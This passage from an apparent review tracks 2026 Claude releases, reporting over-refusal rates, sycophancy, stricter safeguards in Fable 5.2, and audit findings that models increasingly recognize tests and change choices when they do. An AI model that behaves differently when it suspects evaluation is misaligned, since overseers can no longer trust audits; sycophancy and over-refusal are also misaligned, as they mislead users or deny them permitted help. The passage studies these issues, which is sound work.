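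The next releases show no steady rise in refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models and handled user wellbeing about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and that its results on mental health were comparable to Opus 5's. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer safe replies to harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs.

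Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models, but clearer communication does not imply more warmth or less sycophancy. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in their safeguards, which are stricter in Fable, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Fable's users may therefore meet more refusals than Mythos's users, even though both versions have the same underlying tendency toward sycophancy.

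Audit scores for the newest models are also harder to trust, because the models increasingly recognize tests. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audit, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, the audit will underestimate its sycophancy in ordinary use. The audit could also overestimate warmth or underestimate over-refusal, so an apparent lack of side effects would be just as uncertain.
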